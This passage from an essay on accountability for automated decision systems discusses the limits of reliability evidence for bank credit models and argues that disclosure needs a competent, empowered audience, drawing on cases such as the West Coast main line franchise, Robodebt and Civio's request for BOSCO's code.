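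Banks rarely have such good evidence, because they can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A bank could learn more by lending small amounts to randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse. Until it does, it may have good evidence that its approvals are reliable but very little evidence about its refusals, which are the decisions people complain about.

Even strong evidence that a system is reliable doesn't explain a particular case. Matthias makes this point in a footnote about lifts. Knowing that 97% of them work almost perfectly doesn't settle who is responsible when one fails. If a bank made the right decision on 97% of 100,000 applications, 3,000 people would still have received a wrong one, and none of them could tell from the average that theirs was wrong.

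Reliability is therefore most useful to a supervisor deciding whether the bank may keep using its model, and least useful to an applicant with a complaint. Vaassen adds that opacity can affect the applicant's own responsibility. If she had no way of knowing that changing jobs would count against her, it seems unfair to blame her for not waiting.

### Disclosure needs an audience

All of this assumes that someone will use the information a company discloses. In *Transparent to whom*, Kemper and Kolkman argue that an organisation can share all its documents, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the recipients can't understand them. They also doubt that guidelines are enough, because advice on the proper use of models dates back to at least 1990 and hasn't prevented repeated failures.

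One example is a British competition to run trains on the West Coast main line. The government cancelled the award in 2012 because officials had made mistakes in assessing the bids. Virgin, the losing bidder, had challenged the decision in court, and officials discovered the mistakes while preparing their defence. Virgin had the expertise to doubt the figures, the money to sue and a court that could force the government to respond. People on benefits seldom have any of these advantages when acting alone, and many victims of Robodebt got compensation only through class actions.

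In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford warn that transparency can lose its purpose if the people who see a problem have no power to change anything. They also recommend examining the whole system, including the people who run it, rather than only its software.

Cobbe and colleagues question whether the public should have to be the audience. Most people have little interest in how machine learning works and often can't avoid the systems that judge them. If a bank's customers have to find its mistakes, attention may shift away from the managers who chose the model.

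Disclosure can be useful even before anyone reads it. Bovens notes that accountability also works by prevention, since people behave differently if they expect to have to justify their actions. A bank that must publish its refusal rates for men and women may correct a difference before anyone notices it. But this effect depends on the bank believing that somebody competent will look at the figures and be able to act on them.

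An audience with expertise and a legal right to information may still not get it. Civio, for example, was still waiting for BOSCO's source code months after winning in court.
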